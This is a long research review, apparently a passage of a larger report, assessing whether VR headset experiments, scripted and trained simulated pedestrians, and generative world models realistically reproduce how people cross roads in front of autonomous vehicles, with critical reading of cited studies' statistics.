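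The Toronto results make it doubtful that people generally take more risks around AVs, or that AVs generally leave them less room, as the Newcastle results alone might have suggested. Al-Haideri and colleagues suggest that local context matters, but their analysis doesn't identify what differs between the two cities. They also treated sessions as independent, although every volunteer contributed many, which makes the Newcastle difference look more certain than it is. They reduced the recordings from ten measurements a second to one, so the data could miss a brief hesitation.

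A headset can also record people on real streets. For *EgoTraj* (2026), 75 volunteers wore one that showed them their actual surroundings through a camera while it tracked their eyes and movements. Each walked for about eight minutes along pavements, over crosswalks and beside busy roads. The researchers did not have to assume that people behave the same way on a virtual street as on a real one, although wearing the headset may still have affected behaviour. Because the traffic was real, they could not stage dangerous encounters.

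## Whether people cross a virtual road as they cross a real one

To measure whether people cross a virtual road as they cross a real one, researchers have to compare what people do in front of real traffic and matching virtual traffic. Questionnaires about presence and outside judges' ratings of recorded paths are not enough, because a volunteer can feel present on a virtual street and leave a natural-looking path, yet still step off the kerb at a different moment than they would outdoors.

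Psychologists divide presence in a virtual environment into two illusions, as described in *Eliciting real cravings with virtual food*, a paper on VR in eating research. Place illusion is the sense of being there, and plausibility is the sense that the events in the scene are really happening. People can have both while knowing that the scene is artificial. They can also have one without the other, so a volunteer may feel that they are standing on a pavement but not that the approaching car could hurt them.

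### How real it felt

Weng and colleagues gave 62 people a questionnaire after they had crossed virtual streets in JaywalkerVR. On a scale of 1 to 7, the volunteers' average ratings were 5.6 for their sense of presence, 5.5 for their sense of agency (how freely they could move and control the virtual body), and 5.3 for the similarity of their behaviour and experience to real life. The researchers think the lower similarity score may show that a strong sense of presence does not guarantee that people behave exactly as they do in real life. They suspect novelty played a part, since most volunteers had rarely used VR.

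The similarity score is less reliable than it looks. It combines three questions, which averaged 5.0 for body movements, 5.3 for decisions about when to act and 4.8 for mental effort. Their mean is 5.0, not 5.3. The effort question also asked whether the tasks were less or more demanding than on a real street, so a perfect match would presumably score 4, and 4.8 means that VR was somewhat more demanding.

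The question most relevant to safety was whether volunteers often thought that the vehicles could have hit and injured them. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale printed as running from 1 ("very much so") to 7 ("not at all"), and nothing else in the paper shows whether the volunteers saw the labels in that order. If they did, they mostly did not fear the cars, and the presence score should be about 5.2. If the printed labels are a mistake, the volunteers mostly feared the cars.

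The written answers are more informative than the averages. Some volunteers said they moved more hesitantly than on a real street. Others said they hurried because they could not see to the side or because the cars behaved erratically, and some took more risks because a virtual car could not hurt them. Some stumbled at a virtual kerb where the classroom floor was flat. If half of a group became bolder and half more timid, their average could match real life even though hardly anyone was behaving normally.

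Some researchers offer questionnaires as their main evidence of realism. Li and colleagues, whose volunteers crossed in front of virtual shuttles, report four sets of answers to show that the scene "produced realistic behavior". Immersion averaged 5.92 out of 7 and trust in the shuttle 5.18, and the volunteers' answers about their walking habits suggested a fairly cautious group. The answers are useful background on the volunteers, but they don't show how anyone behaved when crossing a real street.

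### How real the paths looked

Weng and colleagues also asked outsiders to judge the recordings. Each respondent watched three pairs of short animations and chose the one in each pair that looked more real. A red dot represented the pedestrian, and blue rectangles represented the vehicles. The animations showed the real paths of the seven jaywalkers filmed by drone, eight VR paths and two synthetic paths made of straight segments.

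In 732 comparisons between a real path and a VR path, respondents picked the real one 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. They could often tell the difference, though far from always. When one of the paths was synthetic, they preferred the human path about 89 per cent of the time, but a dot that moves in straight segments is easy to recognise as fake.

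The paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 290 respondents, but the results give 302, which fits the total of 906 comparisons at three per respondent. According to the text, respondents chose the VR path over the real one in 36.5 per cent of comparisons, but the table implies 35.5 per cent.

The paper also contains a larger error. It reports that VR paths won 59 per cent of all their comparisons, not far below the 67 per cent for real paths. But each of the 906 comparisons had exactly one winner. Real paths won 547 and synthetic paths 19, which leaves 340 wins for VR paths, or 41 per cent of the 822 comparisons in which they appeared. The wins and losses for VR seem to have been swapped in the table. The correct figure makes it hard to agree with the paper's description of VR data as "mostly indistinguishable" from real data.

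The large number of comparisons also makes the survey look more precise than it is. Seven real paths and eight VR paths make only 56 pairs, so respondents judged each pair about 13 times. More respondents would have given a better idea of how those 15 paths looked, but not of how people generally walk in VR. The real paths were also a narrow sample, because all seven jaywalkers crossed the same street within the same hour.

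Respondents may have recognised some of the VR paths from the rectangles representing vehicles, without looking at the dot representing the pedestrian. The real street had fewer vehicles and more irregular gaps, while cars in the CARLA simulator keep to the exact centre of the lane. However, the dot hid posture, head movements and hand position, cues that might have made the VR pedestrians easier to spot. The researchers also smoothed the real paths to resemble the VR recordings, which may have removed brief hesitations.

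One respondent, who identified the real path every time, wrote that the fake pedestrians crossed dangerously close to vehicles and sometimes stopped in the middle of the road. Weng and colleagues reply, correctly, that some real jaywalkers do this too, but we can't infer from this whether these volunteers would have done so on a real street with the same traffic.

### Matching the values or only the direction

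*Beyond Basics*, a paper on driving simulators, explains two standards that researchers use to judge a simulator's accuracy. A simulator has absolute validity if measurements of people's behaviour are the same in the simulator as on the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions has the same effect in both. Suppose alcohol makes drivers swerve more both in the simulator and on the road, but all drivers, drunk or sober, swerve more in the simulator. The simulator then has relative but not absolute validity.

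*Gait differences in overground walking between real and immersive virtual environments* found that people took shorter, slower steps in VR than in a real room, but those who walked fast in one also tended to walk fast in the other.

An engineer choosing between two warning lights may only need to know which one makes people wait, so relative validity could be enough. Estimating how often an AV will hit someone requires the actual values, because a collision depends on exactly when the person steps out and how fast they walk. A trajectory-prediction model also needs roughly correct values, since it forecasts positions in metres.

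The best evidence for absolute validity comes from *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023), which compared behaviour at a real crossing between intersections with behaviour in a virtual copy. The median gap in traffic that people accepted was 8.05 seconds on the street and 8.20 seconds in VR. Their average walking speed was 3.32 miles per hour on the street and 3.52 in VR. Neither difference was statistically significant.

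A result like this shows only that the experiment did not detect a difference between the two settings, not that they are equivalent. Small experiments can miss large differences, so a simulator could pass because few people tried it. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and check whether the data rule out anything larger. Here the measured differences are small enough that the match is probably good, at least for comfortable gaps. At those walking speeds, a person needs less than five seconds to cross a seven-metre road, so an eight-second gap leaves more than three seconds to spare.

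### A test track, a projection room and a headset

In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments* (Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, 2021), virtual crossing decisions matched real ones less closely when the gap between cars was shorter. The study compared three groups, each of 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 35. The first group stood on a car park near Munich while two cars drove past at 30 or 50 kilometres per hour, with a gap of one to five seconds between them. Participants stepped forward if they thought the gap was long enough to cross safely, but did not cross. The second group did the same in a room with a virtual copy of the car park projected around them, and the third saw the virtual car park in a headset.

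The researchers had measured each person's walking speed beforehand, so they could work out whether the person would have cleared the second car's path before it arrived. The table lists crossings as unsafe if the car would have arrived first.

| | Test track | Projection room | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Accepted crossings that were unsafe | 3.8% (11) | 11.5% (31) | 2.8% (6) |
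| Effect of higher speed on acceptance (95% interval) | 2.0 (−0.4 to 4.6) | 3.0 (0.6 to 5.7) | 3.1 (0.3 to 6.1) |

Overall gap acceptance in the projection room was close to that on the test track. But people in the projection room started later and were more willing to accept small gaps, so about three times as many of their crossings would have been unsafe. People in the headset also started later than those on the track, typically by about 0.4 seconds, but they turned down more gaps, and slightly fewer of their crossings would have been unsafe. A simulator can therefore reproduce gap acceptance closely and still give a badly wrong rate of unsafe crossings, which matters more for safety.

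Participants in both simulators were significantly more likely to accept a gap of a given length when the cars were faster. On the test track, this effect was not statistically significant. Schneider and colleagues present this as an important difference between virtual and real settings, and it may well be one. However, the three estimates overlap heavily, and the test-track estimate also points towards more acceptance at higher speed. The results are better evidence that speed affects people's decisions in simulators than that it has no effect on a real road.

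People in the headset accepted the fewest gaps, although participants' own comments suggested that VR makes people bolder. Those on the test track thought they would take more risks in real traffic, while those in the simulators tended to think they would be more careful there. This is another reason to be wary of asking volunteers whether they behaved normally.

Each group had different participants, and the simulators were in France while the track was in Germany. Schneider and colleagues doubt that national differences explain the results, since the limited evidence suggests that Germans are, if anything, more patient. The real-world test used a car park and two cooperative drivers, so the experiment compares VR with a safe, simplified version of an ordinary street.

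### Why VR makes people bolder in some studies and more cautious in others

Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, tested 30 people with both a real approaching car and a virtual one, and found that they were willing to cross with the car closer in virtual reality (VR). Participants had to step back as soon as they thought it was no longer safe to cross. According to Schneider and colleagues, they did so when the car was about 2 seconds away in VR and 2.8 seconds away in reality.

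The contradiction may come from the task. Hesitation looks cautious when people must step forward to accept a gap, but bold when they must step back to reject one. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in VR are slower to commit to either decision, perhaps because they have less visual information. That would explain both results. Researchers could test it by giving the same people both tasks in the same headset.

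Hesitation would also fit the results of *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024). Eighteen people walked over a crosswalk in front of a real AV in Spain and over a virtual copy of it. The car approached at 30 kilometres per hour and always stopped, braking either gently or more sharply. In half of the crossings, a light on the front of the car turned from red to green to show that it had detected the pedestrian.

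When the light was off, people in VR let the car get closer before crossing. The car was braking, so they were waiting longer to see whether it would stop, and they also reported feeling less safe than on the real crosswalk. If the car had kept its speed, crossing at a shorter distance would have been riskier. A shorter distance to the car can therefore indicate caution in one experiment and boldness in another. With the light on, the difference in distance was too small to distinguish from chance, although people in VR still walked more slowly and watched the car for longer.

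Martín Serrano and colleagues were more than 99 per cent certain that, when the light was off, people were more cautious in VR than on a real road. They calculated this figure by combining four statistical tests using a method that assumes the tests are independent. These tests were not independent, because all four used the same 18 people and an approaching car gets closer the longer someone waits. The true certainty must therefore be lower, although the questionnaire results are consistent with the measured distances.

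Their experiment also includes a failure of relative validity. When the car braked sharply, the light led people to start crossing earlier in VR but had no clear effect at the real crosswalk. Testing the light only in VR would have overstated its effect. The researchers suspect that the virtual light stood out more than the real one, which they could correct by dimming the virtual light.

Even within VR, results can depend on whether participants walk across the road or only signal that they would. In *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, Qi and Menozzi (2023) had 24 people wearing headsets face a virtual AV. In some trials, participants walked across the road at the last moment they thought possible, and in others they only took steps at the kerb to signal their decision. They accepted shorter gaps and reported less stress when they did not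 have to cross. Experiments with real cars often use steps or gestures because crossing would be unsafe. A researcher who compares such an experiment with a VR study in which people walk across may therefore attribute a difference to the headset when it comes from the task.

#### Judging speed

Feldstein and Dyszak found that people judged the real car by how soon it would arrive, but seemed to judge the virtual one by how far away it was. Someone willing to cross whenever a car is at least 30 metres away would accept a gap of 3.6 seconds at 30 kilometres per hour, but only 2.2 seconds at 50. Judging by distance would also explain why faster cars made people in the simulators more willing to cross, because a three-second gap is 25 metres at 30 kilometres per hour and 42 metres at 50.

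This bias could be dangerous in training data. A trajectory-prediction model trained on headset recordings might overestimate how readily pedestrians step out in front of fast cars and underestimate how readily they do so in front of slow ones. Adding more volunteers would not remove the bias, because they would tend to share it.

In *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (2020), Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues had people do the same tasks on matched real and virtual streets. Their estimates of distance did not differ significantly between the two, but their estimates of speed did. The virtual cars seemed faster, according to *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), which reviews such comparisons. A pedestrian who overestimates a car's speed will probably wait for a longer gap.

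Researchers disagree about whether these people became more cautious. *The Reality of Virtual Reality*, a 2018 paper by the same group, reports no difference between the settings for most tasks. Schneider and colleagues count its results as evidence of caution because the share of people who intended to cross fell from 26.5 per cent when they moved to VR. Both readings can be correct if the fall was too small to rule out chance. Bhagavathula and colleagues conclude that VR is usable for evaluating pedestrian safety at vehicle speeds up to 25 miles per hour. That limit is sensible because errors in judging speed probably matter more when cars are faster.

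Better equipment might reduce the problem. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half their field of vision, suggests sharper displays, longer approaches and realistic sound. Display resolution limits how far away a pedestrian can judge a car. If people can judge virtual cars only within 100 metres, as Schneider and colleagues suppose for illustration, they have 12 seconds to watch a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour but only 7.2 seconds at 50. Weng and colleagues left the traffic silent so that volunteers could hear their instructions.

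#### Equipment and space

In *Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 179 people of various ages walking normally, walking fast and running in a real setting, a spacious virtual setting and a narrow virtual setting. Speed, stride length and path straightness differed between the real and virtual settings, but limb angles did not. The narrow setting significantly distorted movement.

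Even in the spacious setting, people kept to a straight line for only about the first 2.8 metres. After that they drifted, and the drift was larger for older people and at higher speeds. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend walking at a normal pace for no more than about 2.8 metres. That is less than half the width of an ordinary two-lane road, so a virtual crossing that follows this advice would end before the pedestrian reached the far lane. The advice also excludes running, which is one of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to record.

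Martín Serrano and colleagues could show their scene at only 15 to 20 frames per second, which may have contributed to their volunteers' slow walking. Their results might not apply to a system with a higher frame rate.

Comparisons between headsets and projection rooms have also given mixed results. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which people in headsets accepted smaller gaps than people facing large screens, the reverse of their own finding. In another study they cite, children aged 11 and 12 crossed more slowly and had more collisions in a headset than in a projection room. Results from young adults, who make up most of the volunteers in this research, may therefore be a poor guide to how well a headset reproduces the way children cross.

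A stronger feeling of presence does not reliably bring behaviour closer to reality. Headsets generally produce more presence than projection rooms, according to *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity* (Spitzer and Graham, 2025), but in the Munich and Versailles study the share of gaps accepted was further from the test-track result with headsets than with projection. Volunteers in the Spanish crosswalk study rated presence in the virtual surroundings 4.34 out of 5, yet still behaved differently than they did at the real crosswalk. Bhagavathula and colleagues found that presence differed significantly between the real and virtual streets, but the intention to cross did not.

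#### Knowing that the car is not real

Some JaywalkerVR volunteers said they acted boldly because they were in no danger. But taking part in an experiment can make people behave better than usual, and a virtual street gives them time to think about what they are doing.

Wiczorek and Protzak (2022), in *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing*, tested a walking frame that detects the kerb and vibrates cuffs on the user's arms as a reminder to check for traffic. Twenty-three people aged 65 or over tried a simulated version in a VR headset, and 26 others tried a prototype on real streets in Berlin. In VR, people stopped before the road in a small share of trials, and somewhat more often with the reminder than without it. On the real streets, people stopped too rarely for the researchers to analyse stopping, so they instead measured how long people took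 to approach the road, and the reminder made no difference to this time.

Wiczorek and Protzak think that VR prompted people to cross as they had been taught to, while on the street they followed their long-standing habit of checking for traffic without stopping. This is plausible, but the two tests differed in too many ways to confirm it. The virtual roads had cars in half of the trials, whereas the real streets were quiet. The simulated reminder always worked, while the prototype missed about 8 per cent of kerbs. The researchers wanted to evaluate the walking frame, not to measure how behaviour differed between VR and the street.

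People turned their heads more often with the reminder both in VR and on the real streets, although the increase on the real streets was small and fell just short of statistical significance. The VR results would still have misled a designer who hoped that the frame would make people stop.

### Near-collisions

The comparisons with real cars involve ordinary crossings, because researchers have to keep the real-world trials safe. The people on the test track near Munich never entered the lane. The AV in Spain always stopped, and it carried a backup driver and a supervisor with an emergency stop. In Berlin, the researchers chose unmarked crossing points with a clear view and little traffic. Any claim that VR shows how people act in the last second before a collision is an extrapolation from these much safer encounters.

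Researchers have used only VR to record how pedestrians react when a car is about to hit them. In *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2021) put volunteers into virtual emergencies, and 70 per cent avoided the car by changing speed or direction. Those who escaped took about 0.2 seconds to decide what to do, compared with 0.41 seconds for those whom the car hit. In *Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts*, people who dodged backwards needed at least 1.6 seconds to react, and those who dodged forwards needed at least 1.8. These measurements would be very useful to an engineer simulating a pedestrian in danger, but checking them against real behaviour would mean exposing a matched group to a car that might actually hit them.

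People may react realistically to a virtual car that startles them, because they have little time to reflect that it is not real. When Qi and Menozzi allowed collisions in a pilot test, six of the seven volunteers found them frightening, and four dodged so abruptly that they risked hitting a wall or the experimenter. The researchers then made the car vanish before it could touch anyone. The dodging shows that a virtual car can trigger a strong defensive reaction, but not that people dodge at the same moment or in the same direction as they would on a street.

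The known errors would also matter more in an emergency. A 0.4-second delay makes little difference to somebody with an eight-second gap, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than five metres in those 0.4 seconds. People in danger depend heavily on side vision, sound and judgements of speed, all of which current headsets can impair. They may also need to run, and Zou and colleagues found larger deviations from a straight path when people ran. Volunteers who have met ten virtual cars also expect another one, whereas most people who step out from behind a parked van aren't expecting a car.

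Researchers could safely test some of the ways people might cross a virtual road differently by rebuilding real near misses from drone footage, such as the close encounters filmed in Shenzhen, and putting volunteers in the pedestrian's place. If the volunteers stopped, retreated and sped up about as often and as quickly as the people on film, that would be much better evidence of realistic behavior than a presence score. The comparison would need many encounters of each kind, since a single near miss shows only what one person did.

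## Pedestrians and streets generated by software

A volunteer in a headset decides when to step into the road, even if the headset distorts the decision. A software pedestrian's behaviour can instead come from rules written by programmers, training on recordings of real people, or a world model that has learned patterns of movement from large amounts of video.

### Rules for crossing a road

CARLA, the simulator behind JaywalkerVR, comes with its own pedestrians, but only about 9 per cent of them cross the road. Its route-finding system treats the road surface as an obstacle, so pedestrians mostly keep to the pavement. ARCANE-PedSynth, a free tool from Riaz and colleagues, raises the share to between 40 and 75 per cent. CARLA steers each pedestrian along the pavement until they are due to cross, when the tool switches off CARLA's control and sends them over at a right angle to the road.

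Every pedestrian belongs to one of five types: business people (30 per cent), casual walkers (25), young people (20), parents with a child (15) and elderly people (10). The type determines how fast they walk, how long they hesitate, how attentive they are and how likely they are to cross. Each pedestrian is also always in one of 12 states, and moves between them when set conditions are met. A pedestrian might go from walking on the pavement to looking around, checking the traffic, hesitating and then crossing. The other seven states are crossing suddenly, jaywalking, running, stopping in mid-road, retreating, being distracted and having finished.

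The main rule for stepping out uses time to collision, which is the distance to a vehicle divided by the speed at which it is getting closer. The pedestrian goes only if the shortest time to collision for any nearby vehicle is longer than the sum of three amounts:

- a threshold of 3 to 6 seconds, depending on the type of pedestrian
- a safety buffer of 0.5 to 1 second
- the time needed to cross the road

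A casual walker with a four-second threshold and a 0.75-second buffer takes 5.8 seconds to cross a seven-metre road at 1.2 metres per second, and so needs 10.6 seconds in total. A car 100 metres away at 50 kilometres per hour will arrive in 7.2 seconds, so the walker waits. A young person with the lowest threshold and buffer, walking at 2 metres per second, needs only 7 seconds and sets off in front of the same car.

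Pedestrians who followed this rule would be more cautious than real ones. Even with the lowest settings and a single lane 3.5 metres wide, they would need a gap of more than five seconds to cross. On the test track near Munich, volunteers accepted almost half of the gaps they saw, and none of those gaps was longer than five seconds.

However, ARCANE-PedSynth also has a trigger that seems to bypass the time-to-collision rule. Once the tool has selected a pedestrian to cross, that pedestrian steps out as soon as the car carrying the virtual cameras is 10 to 40 metres away. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 40 metres in 2.9 seconds, and Riaz and colleagues don't explain how this fits with the rule. At 10 metres, the car couldn't stop in time even if it braked at once, so whether it hits the pedestrian depends largely on what the pedestrian does next.

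The trigger produces many close encounters, as its designers intended, but it makes pedestrians cross when a car approaches, whereas real people usually wait. A prediction model trained on the resulting clips might learn that pedestrians tend to step out when a car comes within 40 metres.

Once in the road, the pedestrian stops if a vehicle comes within three metres of the pedestrian's next few steps. A pedestrian who stops in the first 40 per cent of the crossing has a 15 per cent chance of turning back. On a seven-metre road that is the first 2.8 metres, so pedestrians turn back only before they reach the middle of the road.

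The designer's choices therefore determine how common each rare behaviour is. By default, half of the crossers cross normally, a quarter cross suddenly and a quarter jaywalk. Riaz and colleagues drew on observational studies for their five types, but anyone using the tool can change a setting to double the share of sudden crossings. Adjustable shares are convenient for training a model or looking for faults, but estimating risk would still require the real frequencies.

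Riaz and colleagues used the tool to make 533 clips of about 11 seconds each. Of the 3,426 pedestrians in them, 62.5 per cent cross, more than twice the share in JAAD or PIE. They then trained a model to predict crossings in two of CARLA's virtual towns and tested it in another. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed crossings and false alarms, was 89 out of 100. About 60 per cent of the test cases were crossings, so a model that always predicted a crossing would have scored 75.

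The pedestrians in the test town follow the same rules as those in the training towns, so the result mainly shows that a neural network can learn the rules. Riaz and colleagues accept that it does not show how well the model would do on real streets. They also report that adding clips from an earlier version of the tool to real data improved predictions, which is better evidence that scripted pedestrians can help in training.

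### Recorded movements with programmed timing

Ramesh and Azer chose the human movements in HABIT, their CARLA benchmark, from about 30,000 recordings of everyday activities that were not collected for traffic research. Software selected the 5,108 recordings whose written descriptions mentioned walking or similar movements, and people then watched these and removed the unsuitable ones.

The bodies in HABIT therefore move realistically, but the people in the recordings were not deciding whether to cross in front of a car. Each simulated pedestrian stands idle until the car comes close enough or the test scenario sends a signal, and then the recorded movement begins. The software steers pedestrians around walls and parked cars but not around moving vehicles, which can hit them. A pause halfway across the road may look like a response to the car when it was part of the recording.

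Ramesh and Azer tested InterFuser, a research driving model, on two simplified versions of the benchmark. When every pedestrian stood still, InterFuser had 0.16 collisions per kilometre, compared with 5.24 on the full benchmark. But 64 per cent of its braking was unnecessary, and in one case it waited 12 seconds for a pedestrian who was standing still. When pedestrians crossed only from the left, collisions rose to 8.35 per kilometre, because InterFuser kept predicting that they would walk from right to left. Ramesh and Azer attribute this error to an imbalance in the model's training data.

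The directional fault matters however lifelike the pedestrians are, because people often cross from the left. For the same reason, an ordinary scripted pedestrian might well have exposed it. Many of the collisions were probably also slow. HABIT estimates the risk of serious injury from the impact speed, and InterFuser's average risk of 11 per cent on the full benchmark corresponds to an impact at about 8 miles per hour.

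### Pedestrians trained on real conflicts

A trained simulated pedestrian can react to the car without a programmer writing a rule for each reaction. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, by Pu, Xie and colleagues, starts with 336 close encounters that a drone filmed at city intersections. In each, the vehicle and the pedestrian were at some point less than five seconds from colliding, assuming they continued along their curved paths. The recordings contain 9,443 time steps of a tenth of a second, or about 16 minutes.

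Pu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in response to rewards. One neural network controls the vehicle and another the pedestrian. Each receives its own speed, its distance from the other road user and their relative speed, then chooses how to accelerate. The process has three stages:

1. **Learning from recordings.** The networks lose points when their speeds differ from those of the real road users.
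2. **Practising in CARLA.** The networks take over from CARLA's usual controls whenever a collision is less than five seconds away. They lose 200 points for a collision, gain 100 for reaching their destination and still lose points for unrealistic speeds.
3. **Generating encounters.** CARLA starts the vehicle and pedestrian at random positions and speeds, and the networks again take over when they get close.

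The last stage produced the 198,157 episodes of the VPSCI dataset, or about 590 for each real encounter. It took 812 hours of computing, largely because the researchers discarded many runs that did not meet their criteria. In every episode, a car turns right at one of two virtual intersections, with pedestrians crossing in four directions at each.

#### The realism tests

Pu and colleagues tested the realism of their pedestrians and vehicles in four ways.

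| Test | Sample | Result | Comparison data separate from training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing real paths | 67 real encounters | 7.2 cm on average | Yes, but from the same drone dataset |
| Severity of conflicts | Generated episodes and the drone dataset | Median time to collision of 2.01 seconds in both | No |
| When pedestrians give way | Generated episodes and the drone dataset | Similar pattern by speed and distance | No |
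| Ratings of realism | 12 videos, 51 raters (44 kept) | Generated and real videos 0.01 points apart on a five-point scale | Not stated |

Only the path test clearly separates training encounters from test encounters: the researchers trained on 269 and held back the other 67. Elsewhere they describe training on all 336, so the version that generated the dataset may have learned from the 67 too. The same 7.2-centimetre figure also appears in their comparison of ways to balance the rewards. If they used the held-back encounters to choose the best balance, the result looks somewhat better than it should.

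The error was already only 7.8 centimetres before any training in CARLA, so the simulator made the paths barely more accurate. Pu and colleagues tried seven fixed balances of rewards, and each raised the error to between 16 and 25 centimetres. Only a balance that changed during training kept the networks' paths close to the real ones.

The match in severity is very close, but it compares the generated episodes with the dataset used to train the networks. It shows that the networks preserved a pattern in their source, which is useful to know because the simulator could have destroyed it, but not that people at other intersections behave this way. Pu and colleagues used two other real datasets only to show that more of their own episodes were dangerous. Every generated episode has a time to collision below five seconds because the researchers discarded the rest.

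People with a background in transport watched four generated encounters, four real ones redrawn in CARLA and four with CARLA's default controls, all from above, and rated how realistic they looked. The default controls scored about 1.6 points lower than the others, so the trained behaviour is a clear improvement on CARLA's own. The generated encounters scored nearly the same as the real ones, but this is weaker evidence, because only four of the 198,157 generated clips were rated and a view from above hides most of what a pedestrian's body does.

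#### What the extra episodes can add

Random starting positions and speeds put cars and pedestrians into combinations that the drone never filmed. The simulator then computes the outcomes, such as whether a car turning at a certain speed can stop. These results provide new and useful information about vehicles and geometry, but the pedestrian's reactions still come from 336 recordings, the rewards that the researchers chose, and the network's output in situations between and beyond the recorded ones.

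By the calculation used earlier for miles without a death, a behaviour that nobody showed in 336 encounters could still occur in up to about 0.9 per cent of similar encounters (3 divided by 336). The formula is not valid for the 198,157 episodes, where it would give 0.0015 per cent, because they are not independent observations of people.

Pu and colleagues argue that 336 encounters are enough, since the training results hardly improved after the first 200. This seems right for the kind of behaviour in the recordings. But results also level off when new examples resemble the old ones, and the researchers describe the recordings as behaviourally homogeneous. Footage of children, or from a city where people behave differently, might add a lot.

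Training in the simulator may also remove behaviour seen on real streets. The penalty for collisions teaches the pedestrian and the driver to cooperate, and the pedestrian always knows the car's exact distance and speed. No pedestrian looks at a phone or steps out from behind a van without seeing the car. A driverless car tested only against these pedestrians would encounter people who are unusually good at avoiding it. Pu and colleagues leave distracted and elderly pedestrians to future work.

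Simulated encounters may work best as a supplement to real ones. Waabi's *Conditional Flow VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* describes training a generator on a mixture of real driving and about 10,000 scripted dangerous scenarios. When the company tested it on real dangerous scenarios, training on both kinds of data gave better results than training on either alone. The scripted scenarios involved vehicles cutting in or braking hard, so the best mixture for pedestrian encounters could be quite different.

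### Streets generated by a world model

CARLA's artists and programmers built its streets by hand. A world model instead generates what the car's sensors would record next, based on the scene so far and the car's actions. The driving software reacts to each generated moment, and the world model then generates the next one.

Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos. Ordinary video contains no lidar measurements, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data that match the camera images.

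Waymo's engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, editing the layout of the scene (including where other road users are and how they behave), or describing the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. They can also start from a real drive and send the car along a different route. Simulators that only reconstruct the recorded scene break down when the new route shows places the cameras never saw, but a world model fills these in with plausible guesses. If a parked van blocked the view in the original recording, engineers can't learn from the model whether a child was behind it.

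An engineer can specify a pedestrian's behaviour in this simulator as part of the layout, or the model can generate it from patterns learned from video. In its account, Waymo does not explain how the two work together or give any validation figures. The company shows 14 examples of extreme weather, dangerous events and unusual objects. Only one includes a pedestrian, the person dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

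Wayve, a British driverless-car company, has published more about how its world models work. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates video of British, American and German streets for several cameras at once. The model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a scene, a process called diffusion. Engineers specify the car's motion, the arrangement of other road users, the conditions and the type of road. These controls are similar to Waymo's, but GAIA-2 generates only video, not lidar data.

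Wayve's next model, GAIA-3, is twice the size of its predecessor and was trained on ten times as much data, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). Wayve says that simulated tests closely matched real driving in early studies, and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The second claim is hard to interpret without the original rate, because a fall from 50 per cent to 10 per cent would matter much more than a fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Neither claim concerns pedestrians specifically. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to find out whether models like GAIA-3 are reliable enough for safety evaluation.

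The research group OpenDriveLab trained a car's driving software on generated variations of rare, dangerous scenes. The training cut collisions by 45.5 per cent in an industrial simulator, and the software then drove 200 kilometres on real roads without a human taking over. That result is compatible with an average of one takeover every 67 kilometres, so the road test provides very little evidence about rare events. The simulator result is more informative, but only to the extent that the simulator is realistic.

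#### Appearance, physics and behaviour

A generated street can look realistic even when its objects move incorrectly, and its pedestrians can behave unrealistically even when the objects move correctly. Researchers have measured appearance, motion and pedestrian behavior separately, though mostly in published research models.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scored driving world models on 24 measures of appearance, geometry, physics and usefulness. No model was best at everything, and those with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics. Software trained on real images was also 30 to 50 per cent less accurate at tasks such as detecting objects when it was given some of the attractive videos. A car's software may therefore fail in a generated street because of a flaw in the picture that its cameras would never record in a real one.

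The most precise evidence on physics comes from *VehDyn* (2026), which compared the motion in videos from 12 world models with an engineering simulation of a real car. The cars' paths were nearly perfect, but no model reached 92 per cent of the reference score for forces and accelerations. A video's visual quality was only weakly related to how accurately the car moved. The test used one car on an empty road, so it did not cover how cars and pedestrians interact.

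Human behaviour has the least evidence. Liang and colleagues asked people to rate pedestrians from 1 to 10 on their proportions and the way they walked, which reflect appearance and movement more than decisions. People also rated "behavioral safety", giving lower scores for abrupt or unrealistic crossings. This makes sense for a model meant to generate normal traffic, but it could be counterproductive for safety validation, because a child running into the road would lower the score however realistic the child was.

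In *PEDRA*, Appelle and Lynch (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour. They gave general-purpose video models either a frame from real footage of pedestrians or a written description of a public place, and asked for a video of people walking. Software then tracked each person and converted the track into a path seen from above. Appelle and Lynch compared the speeds, accelerations, spacing and collisions with those in real recordings. They used 530 starting frames from five scenes and, for the written descriptions, 900 videos per model.

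The best models produced plausible crowds, in which people kept their distance and moved in sensible patterns, but pedestrians frequently merged with each other or disappeared. If a pedestrian disappeared from the lane during a test, a driverless car that would have hit them would pass. The method could also overestimate how fast children walk, because it enlarges any scene whose people average less than 1.4 metres tall until the average is 1.7 metres. The study measured how people move around each other in public places, but did not test whether someone at a kerb waits, crosses or turns back as a car approaches.

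*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it an open question whether photorealism improves a car's planning or is useful only for producing extra training data.

### How these methods compare with headsets

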